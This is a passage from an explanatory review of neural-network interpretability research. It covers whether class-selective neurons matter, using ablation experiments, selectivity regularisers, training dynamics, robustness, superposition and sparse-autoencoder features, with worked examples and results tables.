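Removing some selective neurons lowered the loss. In AlexNet's fc6, this was true of 597 neurons with above-median selectivity, or about 29% of the selective half. Removing these neurons generally made the network worse at the class they responded to most and better at the others. The improvement on other classes is partly a result of choosing neurons whose removal lowered the total loss, since that can happen only if the loss falls on some classes. The selection did not guarantee harm to the neuron's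 own class, so that result is more informative.

A likely explanation is that class-selective neurons sometimes respond to images of other classes. A neuron that raises the score for "ladybug" helps the network recognize ladybugs, but if it also responds to some strawberries, it makes the network less confident that they are strawberries. Because there are so many more images of other classes, the harm can outweigh the benefit.

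When Kanda and colleagues removed many neurons at once, accuracy was highest if the remaining ones included both selective and less selective neurons, so a network wouldn't necessarily do better without selective neurons. They use "non-selective" as a relative term. Their example of a non-selective neuron has a selectivity score of 0.71, which means it still responds about six times as strongly to its preferred class as to the others.

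The results are also limited because they come from only the five images per class that the networks classified best. The networks may have enough other evidence to identify the class in such easy images without a selective neuron, so the neuron could matter more for difficult images than these results suggest.

### Removing neurons in order of selectivity

Amjad and colleagues removed many neurons in sequence, because removing just one often has too little effect to reveal much. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and averaged the results over 35 or 50 copies of each. They ranked neurons by mutual information and by a class selectivity measure based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

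KL selectivity = highest value for any class of Σ p(t | class) log₂ [p(t | class) / p(t)]

Here t is the neuron's state, simplified to on or off. p(t) is the probability of that state over all images, and p(t | class) is its probability over images of one class. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is on for every cat image and no others has p(on) = 0.1 and p(on | cat) = 1, so its KL selectivity is log₂(1 / 0.1) = 3.32 bits. A neuron that is on for five of the classes scores log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit.

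Within each layer of an MNIST network, removing the neurons with the highest mutual information or KL selectivity generally reduced accuracy the most. When neurons from all layers were ranked together, removing those with the lowest mutual information reduced accuracy more than removing neurons at random. This doesn't necessarily mean that uninformative neurons matter more, because most of the neurons removed were in the first layer, which later layers depend on.

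This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Six hypothetical neurons show how it works.

| Neuron | Layer | Selectivity | Drop in accuracy when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Early | 0.1 | 4 |
| B | Early | 0.2 | 5 |
| C | Early | 0.3 | 6 |
| D | Late | 0.7 | 1 |
| E | Late | 0.8 | 2 |
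| F | Late | 0.9 | 3 |

Within each layer, removing the more selective neuron always lowers accuracy more, so the rank correlation between selectivity and accuracy loss is 1. Across all six neurons, the correlation is −0.54, because neurons in early layers are less selective but removing them lowers accuracy more.

Amjad and colleagues argue that this resolves the apparent conflict with Morcos and colleagues, but it can't be the whole explanation. Morcos and colleagues also found negative correlations within early layers when they analysed each layer separately, and Kanda and colleagues found negative correlations within single layers too. Differences in training may matter, because the convolutional networks in the Morcos study used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues got less clear results when they used it. Removing neurons in sequence is also a different test from removing them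 individually.

Inactive neurons explain part of the positive relationship within layers. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of the 250 neurons seemed to be active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify images, while removing the other 180 had a negligible effect. An inactive neuron scores 0 on both measures and does nothing, so any index that separates active neurons from inactive ones will appear to predict importance, even if it doesn't predict which active neurons matter most.

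### Neurons selective for edges

Neurons in early layers can be important despite a low class-selectivity index because they are selective for something else, such as upright edges. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita (2018) found that removing neurons with high orientation selectivity reduced a convolutional network's accuracy more than removing those with low orientation selectivity. Amjad and colleagues add that this applied to early layers and that removing filters from deeper layers had little overall effect.

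This is compatible with the negative correlation between class selectivity and damage in early layers. Morcos and colleagues note that they tested only class selectivity, so their results don't show that selectivity in general is unimportant.

### Redundancy

The main objection to removing one neuron at a time is that other neurons may do the same job. Suppose a network has two identical ladybug neurons. For a ladybug photograph, each adds 6 to the ladybug score, giving a total of 12, and the highest score for any other class is 5. Removing either neuron leaves 6, which is still the highest score, so each appears useless when tested alone. Removing both leaves 0, and the network misclassifies the photograph.

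Amjad and colleagues studied a CIFAR-10 network with 500 neurons in its fourth hidden layer. In that layer, 100 of the highest-ranked neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the network did not stop classifying images until about 250 neurons were removed. They also report that Meyes and colleagues, working with a small network trained on MNIST, found that removing two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of removing each alone.

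*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* describes a similar test on a network that recognises faces. Switching off a random 10% of the neurons in every convolutional layer reduced performance only slightly. With 30% to 50% switched off, the later layers did significantly worse, and with 70% to 90% the network could no longer tell people apart.

How much one neuron matters also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues retrained the scene network with dropout in the fifth layer, which randomly switches off half of the layer's neurons in each training step, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Removing a single fifth-layer neuron then did far less damage to the worst-affected class than in the original network, although overall accuracy before any removal was 2% lower. In the fourth layer, which had no dropout, single neurons became more important.

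Morcos and colleagues found that networks that had memorised their training images lost accuracy sooner as neurons were removed. They compared networks trained with correct labels to networks trained with randomly shuffled labels, which can only be memorised. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

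Neurons can also be more important together than their individual scores suggest. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two neurons and two equally common classes. An image belongs to the first class if exactly one of the neurons is active, and to the second if both or neither are. Each neuron is active for half the images in each class, so its CCMAS and mutual information are 0. Together the two neurons determine the class every time, but if either were removed, the network would have to guess.

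### Removing groups of selective neurons

Removing a group of similar neurons reduces the problem of redundancy. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* silenced all the neurons identified as face selective. Recognition suffered more for images that activated these neurons more strongly, with a correlation of −0.61 between activation and the change in performance. The relationship was almost as strong when only the most face-selective 1% in each layer were silenced (−0.54). Silencing face-selective neurons in the first five layers also greatly reduced the response to faces in the sixth, so neurons with similar preferences in different layers appear to be functionally connected.

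For individual classes, the evidence is less consistent. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) examined linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations to find which neurons carry information about a class. The probes pick out highly selective neurons as the most important, but removing the neurons most selective for a class did not consistently make the network worse. A probe can find information that the network doesn't use or can also get from other neurons.

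Removing selective neurons from a trained network, even all of them, cannot show whether the network needed to learn them. Leavitt and Morcos point out that the network's other weights developed with those neurons in place. A large drop in accuracy shows that the trained network relies on the removed neurons, but a network that had never learned selective neurons might have found another way to do the task.

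## Does a network need to learn class-selective neurons?

Convolutional networks can classify images well with far less class selectivity than they normally learn. Selectivity may still help at the very start of training, and the last few layers seem to need some of it throughout. The evidence comes from experiments that change neurons' selectivity during training.

### Adding selectivity to the loss

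Leavitt and Morcos controlled selectivity with a selectivity regulariser, an extra term in the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

The classification loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. CCMAS measures selectivity as the contrast between a neuron's mean activation for its preferred class and for the other classes. The researchers choose α, the weight on selectivity in the training loss. When α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training lowers selectivity, while a positive α has the opposite effect.

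Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 and has a mean selectivity of 0.35. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and with α = −1 the total loss is 1.04. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 would reduce the loss by 0.13, as much as raising the probability of the correct class to 0.57. The more negative α is, the more accuracy the network can lose for the same fall in selectivity and still reduce its total loss.

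For the regulariser, Leavitt and Morcos averaged selectivity as they had in their measurements, within each layer and then across layers, excluding the output layer. As a side effect, the regulariser acts more strongly on each neuron in a small layer, because a neuron in a layer of 64 has eight times as much influence on the mean as one in a layer of 512.

CCMAS can be used in a loss because it changes smoothly with the weights. Precision, the share of a neuron's top-scoring images that belong to one class, changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training.

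### Lowering selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network at each value of α. The table shows how far they could lower mean CCMAS and how test accuracy changed.

| Network and dataset | Normal CCMAS | Lowered to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | Rises from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
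| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About 1 point lower |

At a CCMAS of 0.12, a neuron responds about 1.3 times as strongly to its preferred class as to the others, compared with about twice as strongly at 0.35. ResNet18 kept its normal accuracy with these weaker preferences. Its accuracy got steadily worse only when mean selectivity fell below about 0.10.

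The 2-point gain in ResNet18 doesn't prove that its normal selectivity was harmful. Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so a network can easily overfit, and many kinds of added penalty reduce overfitting. Also, only one of the three networks showed the gain. The evidence is stronger that all three can do without most of their selectivity.

The effect of lowering class selectivity depends on the layer. Lowering it in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little or no difference to ResNet20. Lowering it in only the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point, over a narrow range of α, and made ResNet20 less accurate. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

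A network could also lower its CCMAS without changing what its neurons distinguish. If a neuron has a mean activation of 6 for cats and 2 for everything else, adding 100 to every activation lowers its CCMAS from 0.5 to 0.02, but the next layer can subtract the 100. Precision would not change, because it depends only on how images rank by activation. Leavitt and Morcos found that precision fell along with CCMAS, so the neurons did become less selective, though perhaps by less than one would infer from CCMAS.

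### Raising selectivity

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest strength tested (α = 0.1). In ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. Leavitt and Morcos found that, at a strength of 2 in each direction, ResNet18 was 6 points more accurate with lowered selectivity than with raised selectivity.

They ruled out two simple explanations for the damage. The first was that the regulariser kills neurons, which did happen in ResNet20. Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU, which lets a fraction of each negative sum through, left no dead neurons, but accuracy still collapsed. The second was that neurons get high selectivity scores by outputting zero for nearly every image. But in ResNet20 at α = 0.7, accuracy had already dropped by 5 points while most neurons still responded to more than 80% of images.

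A more likely reason is that a neuron devoted to one class is little help in identifying the others. The early layers of ResNet18 have 64 neurons each, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so these layers can't give every class its own neuron. They do better by detecting edges and colours that many classes share.

### Did selectivity move to combinations of neurons?

The regulariser measures neurons one at a time, so a network could satisfy it by spreading selectivity over several neurons. Suppose every image shows either a cat or a dog. Neuron A outputs 10 for cats and 0 for dogs, and neuron B does the reverse, so both have a CCMAS of 1. Suppose two mixtures, P = 2A + B and Q = A + 2B, then replace them.

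| | Cats | Dogs | CCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Q | 10 | 20 | 0.33 |

The selectivity scores have dropped, but the network still works in essentially the same way, because the next layer can recover the original cat neuron's activation as (2P − Q) / 3.

Leavitt and Morcos first tested for this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the mixtures of one layer's neurons that correlate most closely with mixtures of another layer's neurons. They used a version that gives a distance between two layers, which is 0 if each layer is just a remix of the other, as with the pair A and B and the pair P and Q. As a baseline, they measured the distances between 190 pairs of regularised networks, because separately trained networks always differ somewhat. They then measured the distances for 400 pairs of one regularised and one ordinary network. If the regulariser only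 remixed neurons, the two sets of distances would be similar.

The mixed pairs were further apart than the baseline at every strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18, and the gap grew with the strength. The regulariser therefore did more than remix the neurons. But CCA can't show that the additional change was a loss of selectivity, because a network could move some of its selectivity into mixtures of neurons and also change in other ways.

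In the second test, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer directly for the set of mixtures with the highest possible CCMAS, using one set of images for the search and another for the final score. Stronger regularisation lowered this best score, so selectivity had become harder to find even in mixtures. The mixtures were always more selective than the single neurons, as expected from a search for the highest score.

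Leavitt and Morcos call the best score an upper bound, which is a little too strong. They searched only for mixtures at right angles to each other, and the mixtures that recover A and B from P and Q are not at right angles. They also searched only weighted sums, whereas a later layer with ReLU can combine neurons nonlinearly.

In the last two convolutional layers, the best score was about the same however strongly the network was regularised. Selectivity there may have moved from single neurons into mixtures of neurons. This is hard to avoid, because the output layer of a ResNet calculates each class score as a weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's averaged activations. A network that classifies well must therefore have class-selective mixtures in that layer, however the regulariser changes the selectivity of single neurons.

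### Selectivity during training

If early and middle layers don't need class-selective neurons, it is odd that networks learn them. Ranadive and colleagues looked for the reason by tracking selectivity while training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Selectivity peaks early, after about 2,000 batches of 128 images, or only a fifth of the training set, and then fades in all but the last of the network's four modules.

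They tested whether this early peak matters by applying the regulariser to the first three modules at different times, with α = −20. Networks regularised from the beginning were much less accurate than ordinary ones. Those regularised from epoch 5 were almost as accurate, even though their selectivity dropped too. Starting at any point from epoch 1 to epoch 5 gave similar results, so the harm came from suppressing selectivity in the first epoch.

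Raising selectivity during the first four epochs, or during the first epoch alone, made the networks less accurate. Both raising and lowering selectivity led the networks to predict a few classes too often during the early epochs.

Ranadive and colleagues then removed neurons at different stages of training, either starting with the most selective or in random order. Accuracy is low in the early epochs, so they rescaled it to make the stages comparable. In the first and third modules, removing selective neurons did more damage early in training than later, but the pattern was less clear in the second. Random removal did about the same damage at every stage.

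However, removing random neurons in these three modules always did more damage than removing selective ones, even early in training, when selective neurons were more important than they were later. In the last module, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

One proposed explanation for the class-selective neurons found in early layers at the end of training is that they are left over from its start, when the network behaves almost like a linear one. A stack of linear layers can do nothing that a single linear layer can't, so early layers may start detecting classes directly. ResNets also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output and so carry early features to later layers. The last layers could use these crude class detectors until the network learns something better.

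To support this, Ranadive and colleagues used centred kernel alignment to measure whether different modules treat the same images as similar. The first and last modules were very similar in the first few epochs and much less so afterwards. We would expect this if the network were nearly linear, but also if its blocks barely changed their input. Ranadive and colleagues present the explanation as speculation and say that the way early selectivity helps training is still unknown.

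### Can selectivity be useful early and unnecessary later?

These findings are compatible. After epoch 5, the networks regularised from the beginning and those regularised from epoch 5 minimised the same loss, but only the second group did well. A network can therefore combine low selectivity in the first three modules with high accuracy, but training doesn't reach that combination if the penalty is strong from the start. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) similarly reports that, in very small networks with few features present in each input, changing which solution training reaches can make neurons more specialised with no loss of performance.

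But the early peak is better described as useful than as necessary. When Ranadive and colleagues switched the regulariser off after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, whereas with the regulariser left on it had not caught up after 60. Missing the peak therefore did no permanent damage, though selectivity may have developed late, once the regulariser was off.

Mild suppression from the start also does little harm. Ranadive and colleagues saw hardly any difference at α = −1, the strength at which Leavitt and Morcos got their best results with ResNet18. However, the regulariser may slow learning. Leavitt and Morcos report that ResNet18 normally took 35 epochs to reach 95% of its highest accuracy, but up to 51 epochs with moderate regularisation in either direction.

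The strong penalty could also do harm for reasons unrelated to class selectivity. A network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.4 adds 8 to the loss, so at first the network may reduce the loss more by flattening its neurons' responses than by learning to classify. By epoch 5 it has useful features and can adjust them. An equally strong penalty on some property unrelated to class might do the same early damage, and testing one would show whether it does.

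Batch size makes this concern more serious. Ranadive and colleagues trained with batches of 256 images, which would contain about 226 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, mostly with one image each. If they calculated the regulariser from each batch, as Leavitt and Morcos did, it penalised neurons for responding differently to different images, whatever their class, and a network can hardly learn anything under that restriction.

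Early suppression also harmed the smaller networks ResNet18 and ResNet34, but in those networks selectivity rose sharply at the start of training only in the last two modules. The harm may therefore not come entirely from losing the early peak.

Ranadive and colleagues left the last module out of their main suppression experiments. Its selective neurons mattered throughout training, and ResNet20 lost accuracy when Leavitt and Morcos lowered selectivity in its last three layers. So only the selective neurons in early and middle layers can fairly be described as unnecessary in the end.

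### Other tasks and newer networks

Most later work concerns monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one thing, whether or not that thing is a class. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, tried to discourage such neurons in three kinds of network. Their score needs no labels:

score = (activation − neuron's mean activation)² / variance of its activations

If a neuron's output has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, an output of 7 gives it a score of (7 − 1)² / 2² = 9. During training, the method finds neurons with high scores, replaces their output with their mean, and adjusts the weights so that these neurons respond less strongly next time.

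The gains were small. With tuned settings, ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points for three sizes of Swin-Transformer, an image classifier. The average score of BERT, a language model, rose from 79.6 to 80.5 on a set of language tests. One error measure for a rainfall-forecasting network fell by 4% with tuning but hardly changed without it.

These gains probably did not come from reducing monosemanticity. Wang and colleagues also tried two simpler methods and found that they made neurons in the largest Swin-Transformer slightly more monosemantic. In the two smaller Swin-Transformers, the simpler methods raised accuracy almost as much as the main method did. Temporarily blocking a strongly active neuron may help for the same reason that dropout does.

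*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of research on how networks work internally, cites evidence both for encouraging monosemantic neurons and for inhibiting them, and calls the question unsettled.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies fully connected networks trained on artificial data with up to 50 clusters. Some neurons specialise in one cluster, even though the networks have to predict a number rather than name the cluster. Selectivity may therefore develop without class labels if the data fall into distinct groups.

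*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) tests vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. Topographic training, which encourages neighbouring neurons to respond alike, concentrated the parts of the network that decisions depend on but didn't make single neurons more monosemantic. This is another sign that a neuron's importance and its selectivity can vary separately. But the measure of monosemanticity uses the 100 classes as its concepts, so it could miss neurons that specialise in a texture or a part of an object.

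### Robustness

A network that does well on clean photographs may fail on altered ones, so selectivity could have effects that ordinary test accuracy doesn't show. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested regularised networks on corrupted images, which have defects such as noise or blur, and on adversarial images, to which an attacker has added small pixel changes calculated to make the network fail.

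Lowering selectivity improved accuracy on corrupted images. ResNet18's average accuracy on them rose from 13.5% to 17% at α = −2, and accuracy improved for all 15 types of corruption. ResNet50 improved for 14 of the 15 types, and ResNet20 for 14 of 19 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The results were similar after allowing for differences in accuracy on clean images. Strongly raising selectivity made the networks perform worse.

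For adversarial images, the effect was the opposite, and networks with lower selectivity were easier to fool. Leavitt and Morcos found that small changes to an image altered the output of these networks more. Their neurons were also more consistently sensitive across images, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

Selectivity and robustness seem to affect each other. Training with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each picture, lowered selectivity, while training on adversarial images raised it. But selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong.

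*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the result for corrupted images. They trained ResNet-18 on unlabelled pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, with and without a rule that the entries of its final feature vector can't be negative. The rule makes each entry respond almost entirely to images of one class. They then trained a simple classifier on the features. The more selective features did better on images with added noise. They also did better when 90% of the training labels were wrong, with an accuracy of 48.1% compared with 34.4% without the rule. With correct labels, accuracy was 66.7% with the rule and 66.8% without it.

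The difference may come from which layers the researchers changed. Zhang and colleagues made only the final features more selective, whereas Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity in every convolutional layer. Selective features at the end of a network can make classes easier to separate, while selective neurons near the beginning leave less capacity for the edges and textures that all classes share. If so, a network with unselective early layers and selective final features should perform best on noisy images.

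## Can an index describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things?

A single score can't show that a neuron responds to several unrelated things, and some indexes give such neurons near-perfect scores. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, as opposed to monosemantic. To describe them, researchers have to split each neuron's responses into groups or measure something other than single neurons.

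### Why some neuron features are blurred

A neuron feature is the average of the patches that score highest for a neuron. In VGG-M, some neuron features are too blurred to show a recognisable shape. Rafegas and colleagues report that the blur increases with the variation between the patches, and they suspect that some of these neurons respond to several different shapes. But patches can also vary for other reasons.

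A neuron may respond to one thing in many poses, like the dog-face neuron whose patches average to a brown blur. The patches may also share a property that averaging destroys. Suppose a neuron responds to fine stripes, wherever the dark bars fall. Each pixel is dark in about half of the patches and light in the rest, so the striped patches average to an even grey. Finally, the neuron may be polysemantic, with some patches showing cats and others showing cars.

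The neuron feature can look much the same in all three cases, so telling them apart usually means looking at the patches themselves.

### A high class score for two unrelated things

The Rafegas class index doesn't help find polysemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron's 100 top-scoring images are 50 cats and 50 cars, and the dataset has one class for each. The images come from two classes, so the index is (100 − 2) / 99 = 0.99. This neuron ranks far above the dog-face neuron with images from 40 breeds, which scores 0.61.

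CCMAS has the same weakness, as AlexNet's neuron for maypoles and chainsaws showed. If there are 1,000 equally common classes, and the invented neuron's activation is 10 for every cat and car and 0 for everything else, its mean activation for the 999 classes other than cats is 10 / 999, or about 0.01, and its CCMAS is 0.998.

Real networks contain such neurons. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes one in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 that responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. In Inception V3, another convolutional network, *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) identifies a neuron whose top-scoring images include apples, sports and a net-like pattern.

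### Superposition

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a cat. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across the layer's neurons. Four neurons allow only four directions at right angles to each other, but many more if the angles can differ from 90 degrees.

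The table shows how four neurons could store six features, with two neurons active for each.

| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flower | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bird | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron responds to three unrelated things, so no single neuron can identify any of them. But the next layer can detect cats by calculating A + B − C − D, which is 2 for a cat, −2 for a boat and 0 for everything else. ReLU then sets the −2 to 0.

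This arrangement fails if too many features are present at once. A photograph of a cat and a boat activates all four neurons, as does one of a car and a bird, so the next layer can't distinguish the two photographs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) therefore assumes that far fewer features are active at once than there are neurons, even though the layer stores far more features than it has neurons.

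If layers store features this way, single neurons are the wrong thing to index. Neuron A has a CCMAS of 0.43 across the six classes, whereas the combination A + B − C − D has a CCMAS of 1 after ReLU. The layer contains all the information needed for a perfect cat detector, but indexing its neurons one at a time would not reveal it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks. It is harder to establish in large networks, where nobody has a complete list of the features. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

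Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of two neurons that store one feature each. Rotating the two feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and there are still no more features than neurons. So even without superposition, a feature may correspond to a direction rather than to any single neuron.

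### Grouping the top-scoring images

The simplest remedy is to divide a neuron's top-scoring images into groups and describe each group separately:

1. Collect the images that activate the neuron most, for example the top 100.
2. Run them through an image encoder such as CLIP, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images have similar embeddings.
3. Group the embeddings with k-means clustering.
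4. Check whether the groups are compact and far apart. If they are, calculate a neuron feature and a class index for each one.

For the invented neuron, this would produce one group of cats and one of cars, each with a class index of 1.

*PURE* (2024) applied k-means with two groups to the top 100 images of each of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. For most neurons, the images within each group were more alike than the full set. The improvement was larger for a few hundred neurons, which suggests that these are more polysemantic. A small improvement is weak evidence of this, because dividing almost any set of images into two groups of similar ones has the same effect. The choice of two groups also matters, because one neuron seemed to respond to three things, and dividing its images in two barely made those within each group more alike.

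Different poses of the same object can also form groups. Gupta and Kumar tried to allow for this in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025). Their index multiplies three scores, each scaled from 0 to 1 by comparison with chance:

polysemanticity index = separation of the groups × match with class labels × clarity of the groups' names

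They calculated it for neurons in ResNet-50, using each neuron's 50 top-scoring patches. The patches for one high-scoring neuron included a group of column-like structures and a group of foliage. The patches for a neuron that responds to dogs' faces formed groups for different poses, but this neuron scored lower, mainly because of the naming score.

This index isn't yet reliable enough to count polysemantic neurons. The naming score measures whether CLIP finds one clear name for each group, but not whether the groups have different names. Gupta and Kumar randomly rotate the embeddings to estimate how separate the groups would be by chance, but rotation doesn't change the distances between embeddings. The ranking of neurons also depends on the number of patches, with a correlation of only 0.41 between the rankings for 30 and 50 patches.

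Hesse and colleagues look for the cause of a neuron's responses in the preceding layer. If a neuron responds to two breeds of dog because of a shared feature, mostly the same neurons in that layer should activate it for both. For each of the two classes, they average the contribution of every neuron in the preceding layer, then calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists of averages, which is 1 if the patterns are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. For digital clocks and cauliflowers, the similarity was 0.47. They count a neuron as polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5, a cut-off they chose by hand after finding that almost all pairs of classes below it were also far apart in WordNet.

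They then split the neuron into two copies, one for each class, and remove from each copy the connections that matter mainly for the other class. A third neuron corrects for connections that both copies keep, so the network's output doesn't change. Across all the neurons they split, the copy for the first class had on average 114% of the original activation for that class and −9% for the other. The copy for the second class had 125% for its own class and −21% for the other. Researchers can then calculate an index for each copy. The method relies on class labels, so it may work less well in early layers, and it can't find two unrelated things within one class.

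### Measuring directions

If a feature is spread over many neurons, splitting one neuron recovers only part of it. An alternative is to index a direction, which means treating a weighted sum of activations, such as A + B − C − D, as the activation of a new neuron. Rafegas and colleagues cite Net2Vec, which Fong and Vedaldi introduced in 2018, as an early study of how several neurons together encode a concept.

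The right weights are hard to find. With labelled images, we can train a simple classifier to separate cats from everything else and use its weights, but this works only for concepts that somebody has labelled. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* avoids labels by grouping a neuron's top 100 images according to the whole layer's activations and turning each group into a direction. For the Inception V3 neuron, the images that scored highest along these directions matched the separate categories more closely. But this method could miss a feature that excites many neurons weakly, because its images might not be among the top 100 for any of those neurons.

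### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for many directions at once and needs no labels. It is a second network, trained on one layer's activations, that works in three steps:

1. An encoder multiplies the layer's activations by learned weights to calculate a set of features, usually larger than the number of neurons.
2. The autoencoder keeps only a few features active and sets the rest to 0.
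3. A decoder uses the active features to reconstruct the layer's original activations.

In the basic version, training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + λ × sum of the features' activations

where λ determines how strongly the autoencoder favours having few active features. Other versions keep only the K highest features, so that K sets the number directly. With 12,288 features and K = 20, for example, the autoencoder has to describe each image with about 20 features. This encourages it to learn separate features for things that rarely occur together, such as clocks and cauliflowers. Each feature has its own top-scoring images, so researchers can calculate a neuron feature, a colour index and a class index for it as they would for a neuron.

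### Comparing neurons with features

To test whether this produces more monosemantic units, Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MonoSemanticity score. It measures how similar the images that activate a unit are:

score = sum of (aᵢ × aⱼ × sᵢⱼ) / sum of (aᵢ × aⱼ), over all pairs of different images

Here aᵢ is the unit's activation for image i, rescaled so that its lowest activation is 0 and its highest is 1, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the embeddings of images i and j. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of by the weights. A feature active for only a few images would then score almost 0, so the published scores of up to 1 must come from dividing by the weights.

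Suppose the neuron for cats and cars has a rescaled activation of 1 for its 100 images and 0 for all others. If the similarity is 0.8 between two cats or two cars and 0.1 between a cat and a car, the neuron's score is 0.45, compared with 0.8 for a neuron that responds only to cats. The Rafegas class index would be 0.99 for the cat-and-car neuron and 1 for the cat neuron.

Pach and colleagues tested the image-processing parts of CLIP and a similar network, SigLIP. The table shows average scores for the last layer, for autoencoders with as many features as the layer has neurons, four times as many, or 64 times as many.

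| Network | Encoder that judges similarity | Original neurons | Same number | 4 times | 64 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| CLIP | Smaller CLIP | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| SigLIP | Smaller CLIP | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The features scored higher than the neurons in every case, even when there were no more features than neurons. When scored with DINOv2, the best original CLIP neuron got 0.01. The best feature got 0.82 when there were as many features as neurons, and 1.00 when there were 64 times as many. A perfect score may come from a feature that is active for only a few nearly identical images.

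The original neurons score very low partly because of how the score is calculated. Their activations vary around a middle value, so an ordinary image can have a rescaled activation of about 0.5. Ordinary images far outnumber the ones that activate the neuron most, so the score is close to the average similarity of any two images. A sparse feature is 0 for most images, so only the images that activate it affect its score.

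The comparison may also not apply to convolutional neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that only some layers encourage features to line up with single neurons. ReLU can do this because it acts on each neuron separately. Pach and colleagues took their CLIP activations from places with no such function, so they had less reason to expect monosemantic neurons there than in a network like VGG-M.

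To check the score against human judgement, they also showed 71 people 1,000 pairs of units, with the 16 top-scoring images for each unit, and asked which set of images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Three people judged each pair. The majority's choice matched the score for 79% of pairs overall and for at least 93% of the pairs with the largest score differences. It matched for only 56% of pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1, which is little better than guessing. In the table, the scores of the average CLIP neuron and the average feature differ by at most 0.22 when computed with DINOv2, and people's choices matched the score for about 70% of pairs with a difference of that size.

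### Faults of sparse-autoencoder features

An autoencoder doesn't reproduce the layer exactly, and making its features more monosemantic tends to make the reconstruction worse. When Pach and colleagues allowed one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37, but the autoencoder reproduced only 31% of the variation in CLIP's activations. With 50, it reproduced 75%, and the average score fell to 0.07. An index of the features may therefore describe the original network incompletely.

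*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared several autoencoders on DINOv2. In the table, coherence is how similar a unit's top-scoring images are, and concept match is how well one concept predicts the unit's activation across all images. Accuracy is how often ImageNet photographs are classified correctly from the reconstructed activations.

| Units | Coherence | Concept match | Accuracy (%) |
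|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3 |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2 |
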